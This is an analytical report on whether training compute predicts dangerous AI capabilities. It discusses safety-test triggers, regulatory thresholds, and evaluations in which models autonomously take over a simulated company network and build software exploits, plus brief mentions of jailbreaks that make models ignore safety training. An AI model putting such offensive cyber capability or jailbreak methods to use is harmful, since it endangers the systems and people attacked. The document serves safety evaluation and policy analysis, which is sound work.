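For someone who wants to know who can build a dangerous model, catching up matters more. Suppose that a capability first takes 10²⁵ FLOP. This table shows how much compute it would take later at different rates:

| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
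| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

On 100 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, the original training run would take about eight years. Three years later, training an equally capable model on the same chips would take three and a half months if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, or two weeks if it fell 6-fold a year. A group with too few chips for the original run could by then match its result.

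The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about half the compute of the LaMDA model that had only just begun to do better at 8-digit addition by writing out its steps. Rates measured over a year or two, often from a handful of record-setting models, probably can't continue for that long at the same capability level.

Even the slower rates may not hold over long periods. The 2024 study's central estimate implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not see a reduction of even 10,000 times in their data. They found no compelling evidence that modern methods can make an extremely small model as good as a much larger one.

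### Why some capability boundaries barely moved

If the compute needed for a capability falls several-fold each year, scores at a given compute should rise. But Zhang and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, the score that 98% of models stay below hardly changed from one period to the next.

Part of the explanation is that each period after the first lasted only three months. Over three months, a 3-fold yearly gain is equivalent to using 1.3 times the compute, and a 6-fold gain to using 1.6 times. If scores follow Epoch AI's trend for GPQA Diamond (12 points per tenfold increase in compute), these gains would raise them by only 1.4 and 2.3 points. Zhang's comparison could easily fail to detect changes that small.

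Time can't be the whole explanation, though. The newest models that Zhang and colleagues checked against the old boundaries came out a year after the leaderboard closed. A 6-fold yearly gain should have added about 9 points by then on the same trend, but most of the boundaries still held.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of benchmark. The four stable tests are multiple-choice, and the leaderboard's software scores them by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model can't reason first. On the hardest MATH problems and IFEval, where the boundary did move, the model writes out its answer. Scher's index was bound to show faster progress because it gives reasoning models time to think and includes tasks that involve using tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023.

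Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, in discussing an estimate for image recognition, that the result also depends on how hard the test is. Better methods seem to save little compute on an easy test, because early models can pass it with only a little more. If the test is very hard, early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from better methods.

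The two approaches also measure different models. Scher's method tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. Zhang's boundary excludes, by design, the top 2% of models at each level of compute, which are likely to include the models Scher tracks. A few unusually efficient models could therefore produce rapid catch-up on Scher's measure without moving Zhang's boundary.

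The stable boundaries are compatible with fast algorithmic progress, but they are evidence against applying one rate of progress to every ability. Progress was uneven even within mathematics. Among the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the boundary rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at low compute. If the compute needed had fallen equally at every scale, the boundary would have risen at low compute too.

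### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become 9 times more efficient since 2023, a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount a developer using 2023 methods would have needed to match it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

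These rules are better than a fixed FLOP figure because they account for better methods as well as larger training runs. But they require an estimate of the efficiency gain. If a developer keeps its training compute constant, its effective compute quadruples in 15 months at a 3-fold yearly gain and in 7 months at a 10-fold gain. Developers can reduce the uncertainty in this estimate by running scaling experiments with their own methods, which outsiders can't do.

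Post-training is harder to include. Anthropic estimated in its policy that post-training improves efficiency 3-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's review, Anthropic called this figure informal and gave no reasoning for it.

Both companies later relied less on the multiples. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, kept the fourfold trigger but added a separate one for six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation. OpenAI's April 2025 policy dropped the doubling rule and instead covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, as well as internal agents that represented a substantial increase in capability. This avoids having to estimate effective compute, but it leaves OpenAI to judge what counts as substantial.

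## Whether compute predicts dangerous capabilities

Training compute could predict dangerous capabilities indirectly, because more compute makes a model better at most things, and these may include breaking into computers or helping someone make a virus. This works only to the extent that dangerous skills follow general ability. Where they don't, compute would have to track the dangerous skills directly to predict them. The evidence for either link is strong on written tests of hazardous knowledge, mixed on cyber attacks, and weak for anything that has to work in a laboratory.

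### Hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely general capability and training compute each track scores on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They combined 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into a general score, using the same technique as Ruan and colleagues. The general score accounted for 71% of the variation between models on those benchmarks. They then compared the models' ranking on WMDP with their ranking on the general score and, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate, with their ranking by training compute.

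| Hazardous knowledge | Rank correlation with general score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Computer security | 0.86 | 0.86 |

(Ren and colleagues score WMDP in reverse, so that more hazardous knowledge gives a lower score. The table reverses their signs.)

These correlations are high compared with those between pairs of the ordinary benchmarks, which averaged 0.68. Compute did about as well as the general score, and an outsider can estimate compute without testing the model.

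The sample made a high correlation easy to get, though. It ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to models the size of Llama 3 70B, and such a wide range raises the correlation by itself. All the models also predate the reasoning models of late 2024, so post-training had added little to their compute. And WMDP tests knowledge in much the same way as MMLU, so the two were unlikely to rank the models very differently.

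A developer can also deliberately lower a model's WMDP score through unlearning, which is further training that suppresses particular knowledge, such as virology. Researchers use the benchmark to test unlearning methods. Unlearning adds little to the model's total training compute.

Compute is a poor predictor of whether a model will share what it knows. Ren and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Across three kinds of jailbreak, the correlation between compute and resistance was between −0.09 and −0.23. If anything, models trained with more compute resisted slightly less.

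### Cyber skill and general ability

Newer tests ask models to carry out attacks instead of answering questions about them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran ordinary and cyber benchmarks on the same models in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The other three are closed American models, which CAISI tested with some of their safeguards switched off. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

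| Model | GPQA Diamond | PortBench | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 57.2 |

PortBench tests ordinary programming by having the model rewrite a program in another language. CTF-Archive has 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In ExploitBench, the model gets a known weakness in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and has to use it to build the most powerful attack it can.

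GPQA Diamond scores barely predict the cyber scores. GLM-5.2 scores half a point higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but little more than half as much on ExploitBench. This is mostly because all four models score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, so the test can no longer separate them. PortBench is harder and ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench.

Even PortBench predicts dangerous capabilities only roughly. Mythos Preview scores 2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on PortBench and 16 points higher on ExploitBench, but 5 points lower on CTF-Archive. General programming skill apparently predicts which models are in the top group, but not which of them can write the most dangerous exploits.

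It is unclear whether open models are better or worse at cyber attacks than their general ability suggests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as good at cyber attacks as one from February 2026. That puts it six months behind in general and four months behind on cyber. By contrast, Epoch AI finds that the leading open models have trailed by an average of four months on the ECI since January 2026. Its *Data Insights* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model of October 2026, trailed by six to seven months on a version of the index built only from cyber benchmarks. The two organisations used different tests and looked at different models, which is evidently enough to reverse a difference of two or three months between the general and cyber lags.

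### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a more realistic test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, in 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

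A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and also solved a second network that the first version had failed to solve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that capability can jump like this without a new model release. A compute figure for "Mythos Preview" would therefore have to specify the checkpoint. The scores also depend on inference compute. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

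The network was an easy target because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but that whether it can attack well-defended ones is unknown.

To measure progress over time, AISI uses a larger set of short cyber tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI can't say by how much, because both models solved nearly all of its longest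 tasks, of which there are only six.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead. Both organisations plot ability against release date rather than compute, so their trends can't show whether the recent acceleration came from larger training runs or from better methods. A regulator who tracked only compute might not have predicted the acceleration.

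### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

Some parts of cyber skill seem to take much less compute than others. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear advance in building exploits but is unsure how much better it is at finding weaknesses. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a weakness is easier than finding it in a large program, so the claim doesn't show that small models match Mythos Preview. But if AISLE is right, a compute threshold that exempts small models would exempt some that are useful for part of an attack.

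Real-world results are hard to interpret because they depend on how much people spend running the models. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious weaknesses recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same weaknesses for the same money. A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, produced one minor weakness and four false alarms.

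Greater ability also has not led to a visible rise in harm so far. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence about what attackers could do with the models, because such polls would miss attacks on companies, and because developers restrict access to their strongest cyber models.

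### How far open models trail

Developers can't restrict access to an open-weight model once they have released it. Anyone can remove its safeguards, so its capabilities matter more than how it was trained to behave. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two such models with earlier closed ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Overall, AISI estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025.

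DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than its short-task results suggested. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at cyber attacks even when it was new. AISI can't tell whether open models get stuck because they lack the cyber skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to elicit better performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

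AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also finished the attack once in ten attempts, which no model had done before April.

On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 weaknesses on average. Someone who had seen only the network results would probably have expected Kimi K3 to succeed on a few. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's output, as a possible reason. Closed models often refuse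 to write exploits, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on their output, it may have had few exploits to learn from. This explanation is speculative.

### Biology in the laboratory

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions in 2024, and later exceeded it by up to 60%. But making a virus also takes practical skill, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination, which a written test can't measure.

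In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

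Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models made no measurable difference to this main outcome, although Hong and colleagues had chosen them for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if the group with language models had produced 10 successes instead of 4, compared with 5 in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all the tasks, and they estimate that language models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems likely,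 and a tenfold benefit seems very unlikely.

The participants' chat records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a task in which 69% of their users succeeded, compared with 55% of the other participants. But in a task that required working out genetic sequences and choosing materials, the models often got both wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model.

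AISI's own research is more worrying. It found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus if they had AI models as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The two results are compatible because the models' benchmarks measure something much closer to writing a workable plan than to carrying it out. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, also reports a trial of how much the model helps people write virology protocols. If most beginners fail at the laboratory work, trials that test only written plans or protocols will tend to overstate the danger.

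The laboratory trial is a serious problem for inferring danger from compute, because even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would have led to the wrong expectation about the 153 participants. The trial covers only mid-2025 models and users with four hours of training with them, so stronger models or more practised users could do better. Experts might also gain more than beginners, since they already have the practical skill.

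### Specialised biological models

Specialised models that learn from biological data instead of ordinary text, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also matter for biological weapons. They can be excellent at one task and incapable of anything else. A model that designs proteins, for example, would score nothing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. General ability therefore does not indicate how dangerous these models are.

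Biological models also take far less compute than leading language models. In 2025, Epoch AI found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, none of which was a publicly disclosed biological model. The largest language model on its list, xAI's Grok 3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 46 times as much as any known biological model. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore exempts all known biological models, regardless of their capabilities. President Biden's executive order addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. This lower threshold covers more biological models, but it is still a guess about how much compute a dangerous one needs, and evidence from language models doesn't help to check it.

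### AI research

There is less evidence on AI research. The closest skill with good public tests is software engineering, and general ability predicts it only approximately. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI, at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI. A 3-point lead equals two to three months of progress at the recent pace, so the general index was a good guide to which models were near the top in software engineering, even though it ranked these two in the wrong order.

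Developers test for this ability directly rather than inferring it from compute or a general score. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview's autonomy with evaluations separate from those for chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can also look at how much developers use their own models. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. But usage can also grow because agents have become cheaper to run or easier to supervise, so it is an imperfect measure of ability.

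### The compute behind these models

To test directly whether compute predicts dangerous capabilities, a researcher needs a danger score and a compute figure for the same model. For recent models, the two are rarely public together. AISI and CAISI publish no training compute with their results. This table combines their cyber scores with what is known about each model's compute or size:

| Model | Weights | Known compute or size | Average steps on the network (of 32) | ExploitBench | Other cyber test |
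|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | Cybench 8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | 1.6 trillion parameters | – | – | CTF-Archive 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 744 billion parameters | 11 | 21–24% | CTF-Archive 39% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 2.8 trillion parameters | 17 | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | undisclosed | 16 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | undisclosed | – | 41% | CTF-Archive 71% |
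| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | undisclosed | 22 | 57% | CTF-Archive 66% |

(A dash means that there is no comparable score. The figure for Mythos Preview on the network is for the first checkpoint that AISI tested.)

Only the oldest model has a compute figure in FLOP, and its cyber score comes from a test that has since become too easy. Mythos Preview solves nearly all of Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a score of at most 66% on that test for January 2026.

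The website gmagazine's parameter counts for the three Chinese models can't substitute for compute figures, because all three are mixture-of-experts models, in which only the parameters active for each token count toward compute. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. If the experts are of equal size and contain nearly all of its parameters, about 50 billion are active, and pretraining would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 33 trillion tokens. If some parameters are used for every token, it would pass the threshold with fewer tokens. Moonshot has not published the active count, so Kimi K3 could plausibly be above or below the threshold.

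Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released six months before GLM-5.2, took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Unless GLM-5.2 took more than eight times as much, it used less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Yet GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks at every level of difficulty, while Llama solved only 8% of Cybench. If GLM-5.2 did use less compute, two years of better methods mattered more for cyber ability than the difference in compute did.

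Outsiders can't accurately estimate missing compute figures from test scores either. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on inference compute.

Developers have largely not disclosed the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, which score highest on the most dangerous tasks. The high correlations that Ren and colleagues found come from testing the knowledge of older, much weaker models. Only the developers have the figures to determine whether compute still predicts anything about models that can take over a company network.

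## What a verified compute figure allows one to conclude

If an inspector establishes that a rival developer used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a language model, give or take a factor of two, the inspector can conclude that the developer had a large cluster and the money to run it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that renting the chips for such a run would cost about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions. To say anything useful about the model's abilities, the inspector also needs to know what the figure covers and when the training took place.

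### What the figure covers

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical, and that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute. Fine-tuning's share is no longer that small for every model. If Cursor's account of Composer 2 is right, the base model accounts for only a quarter of the final model's compute. With the same split, a model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have used 4 × 10²⁵ in total. Mistaking one figure for the other could therefore cause a larger error than the measurement itself.

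According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Inspectors could start with cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But these records don't cover a developer's own data centres, and a customer can split a training run between several providers. Power consumption can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

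Chips with tamper-resistant counters would provide better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that the chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. For now, an inspector can at best establish how much compute a developer used at the sites the inspector knows about. If the developer is hiding other sites, the figure is only a lower limit.

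### From compute and date to general ability

Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP can differ widely in ability. Training compute for both GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is estimated to be within about a factor of two of that figure. But Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gap equal to about 19 months of recent progress at the frontier.

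Knowing the model's date narrows this range considerably. The models from May 2025 to January 2026 with estimated compute between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP have ECI scores from only about 141 to 148. An inspector who knew that the rival's model dated from those months could reasonably expect its score to fall in or below that range. The range is harder to estimate for a model from late 2026, because the strongest recent models have no public compute figures.

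The capability boundary gives a similar kind of answer for individual tests, but its public data stop just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the inspector would have to extrapolate slightly. The result would be less reliable for mathematics, where the boundary has moved most.

Predicting capabilities from compute also requires allowing for post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements after pretraining can raise capabilities by as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. These estimates predate reasoning models. Distillation is harder to allow for because its benefit depends on the teacher model, and the 10²⁵ FLOP figure probably doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

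### Which uncertainty dominates

These uncertainties are easier to compare if each is expressed as a multiple of training compute. Suppose the inspector judges the rival's model by comparing it with a well-understood model from two years earlier. The ranges below are rough assumptions, chosen to fit the evidence in earlier sections:

| Source of uncertainty | Assumed range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|
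| Measurement of FLOP | Half to double the estimate | 2 |
| Two years of better methods | Worth 9 to 256 times the compute (3-fold to 16-fold a year) | 5.3 |
| Post-training | Worth 1 to 20 times the compute | 4.5 |
| Quality of the data and recipe, compared with other developers at the time | A third to triple the compute | 3 |

If the four are independent, they combine like other random errors. One takes the base-10 logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares and takes the root:

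√(0.30² + 0.73² + 0.65² + 0.48²) ≈ 1.13

This corresponds to a factor of about 13. The model could be as able as one trained with 13 times more compute than the inspector's central estimate, or 13 times less. Here is how much each additional piece of knowledge would help:

| What the inspector learns | Remaining factor either way |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 13 |
| The exact FLOP figure | 12 |
| How much the post-training is worth | 8 |
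| How the model's contemporaries perform, so that no allowance for two years of progress is needed | 7 |
| Both the post-training and the contemporaries | 3.7 |

Measuring the compute perfectly rather than roughly would hardly narrow the estimate. But a rough measurement helps a lot if the inspector had no idea of the compute before. If the rival's run could have used anywhere from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 190, and measuring the compute to within a factor of two would reduce it to 13.

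Assuming that the errors are independent probably makes the range too narrow. A developer with an unusually good pretraining recipe is probably good at post-training too, in which case the errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls in the middle of the inspector's range, so the measurement can't establish whether the Act's extra duties apply. A more precise measurement might settle that question while barely changing the estimate of the model's ability.

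### A screening example

Inferring danger from general ability is the weakest step. Among older models, compute correlated well with scores on written tests of hazardous knowledge, but access to models with high biology scores made no measurable difference to the main result of a laboratory trial. A compute figure can at most change an inspector's estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous.

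How large a change depends on how many dangerous models there are and how much compute they took. Nobody knows these numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that there are 1,000 models and 20 of them are dangerous, meaning that they could give an attacker serious help. Before learning anything about a model's compute, one should put its chance of being dangerous at 2%. Three possible thresholds might then perform as follows:

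| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it | Dangerous models above it | False alarms | Dangerous models missed | Chance that a model above it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 300 | 19 | 281 | 1 | 6% |
| 10²⁵ | 100 | 16 | 84 | 4 | 16% |
| 10²⁶ | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 40% |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold catches 80% of the dangerous models and about 8.6% of the harmless ones. A dangerous model is therefore 80/8.6, or about 9.3, times as likely as a harmless one to exceed it. Bayes' rule applies this ratio to the odds:

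odds after = odds before × (share of dangerous models above / share of harmless models above)

Before a model's compute is known, the odds that it is dangerous are 20 to 980, a probability of 2%. If the model is above the threshold, the odds are multiplied by 9.3 and become 16 to 84, a probability of 16%. If it is below the threshold, the probability falls to 4 in 900, or 0.4%. A model above the threshold is therefore eight times as likely to be dangerous as one whose compute is unknown, but most models above the threshold are still harmless.

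The rival's model is less alarming than the 16% average suggests, because that average includes the 20 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, 40% of which are dangerous. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP the share is 8 in 80, or 10%, and between 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ it is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. The inspector's range covers the bottom of the higher of these two bands and the top of the lower one. Since danger presumably rises gradually with compute rather than all at once at the threshold, a probability of a few per cent seems about right. A regulator who learns only that a model is "above the threshold" lacks the information to make this estimate.

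A direct test would change the estimated probability that a model is dangerous much more. Suppose a test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the regulator tests only the 100 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 dangerous and 8 harmless models will fail. A model that fails has a 63% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has a 2% chance. Testing all 1,000 models would catch 18 dangerous ones instead of 14, but would take ten times as many tests and produce 98 false alarms instead of 8.

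The threshold also becomes less useful over time. Suppose that, some years later, 300 of 1,000 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Better methods have raised the number of dangerous models to 60, and 24 of those are below the threshold. The threshold now misses 40% of the dangerous models instead of 20%. A model above it has a 12% chance of being dangerous, which is only twice the average of 6%. The regulator has three times as many models to examine and learns less from each compute figure.

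### High, low and changing figures

A high compute figure is good evidence of a developer's resources and intent, but weaker evidence of its model's ability. A developer can use a great deal of compute and still produce a model that is mediocre for its time, as the comparison of Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek-V3 showed. A high figure can still give early warning, because an inspector can see a large training run under way, or a cluster being prepared for one, months before there is a model to test.

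A low figure is reassuring only if it covers everything that contributed to the model. A group that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further may use 10²¹ FLOP of its own and end up with a model that took 10²⁵ in total. If a group distils a stronger model, its own figure likewise omits the compute used to train that model. The inspector also has to be confident that there was no other training run, which is harder to establish than the size of a known one. Low figures provide little reassurance about specialised biological models, which take far less compute than leading language models.

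A change in one developer's compute is often more informative than a single figure. If the developer scales up the same recipe tenfold, an inspector can use the smooth trends within that model family to predict the larger model's performance. The change is also easier to measure, because an inspector who estimates both runs from chip-hours will get the right ratio even if the assumed utilisation is wrong, as long as it is wrong by the same factor for both.

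A fall in compute is harder to interpret, because its cause can't be determined from the compute figure alone. A developer that suddenly uses less may have run short of chips or found a better method, as OpenAI apparently did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### The facts that add most

Apart from direct tests, the release date is the most useful addition to a compute figure and the easiest to get. It lets the inspector compare the model with others from the same period, which reduced the uncertainty from a factor of 13 to a factor of 7 in the earlier calculation. The next most useful additions are the post-training compute and the source of the training data, because a modest amount of reasoning training on a stronger model's output can improve a model more than a large amount without that output.

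Inference capacity also matters because it determines how many copies of the model the rival can run and how long each can work on a problem. Ansari's *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many times. The size of this reduction is hypothetical, but its direction is consistent with the evidence on repeated attempts.

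The training cluster gives some idea of this capacity. If the rival trained for 90 days, it used about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token. At the same utilisation as in training, the cluster could generate 6.4 million tokens per second, enough to run about 130,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Chips usually achieve much lower utilisation when generating text, so the real number might be closer to 13,000. That would still be a large workforce, but it would matter only if the model could do useful work on cyber attacks.

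Direct tests add the most information because they avoid most of the inferences needed to get from compute to capabilities. But they require access to the model, which a rival may refuse, and their results depend on how well the testers elicit the model's capabilities. An inspector who has only a compute figure and a date may have to act on those alone.

### Thresholds in laws and treaty proposals

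Legislators and treaty drafters have chosen quite different thresholds:

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Status in late 2026 | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model |
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked | Reporting to the US government |
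| California and New York laws on frontier models | 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted | Transparency and safety duties |
| Proposals for a pause | 10²⁵ FLOP or lower | Not adopted | Closer scrutiny or a ban |

The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have "high-impact capabilities". According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the Commission can also place a model in this category after considering its benchmark results, parameter count, energy consumption or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models that the threshold misses.

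The EU's July 2026 changes to the AI Act postponed many duties, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the duties for the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The state laws use the same 10²⁶ figure as Biden's order. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that such a threshold is meant to affect only a small number of frontier systems and should rise over time. When the order came out in 2023, no deployed model exceeded 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first in its data to do so.

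Many models will soon exceed the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. These extrapolations date from early 2025, before the shift of compute towards reasoning training was fully visible, but there is little doubt that the counts will rise.

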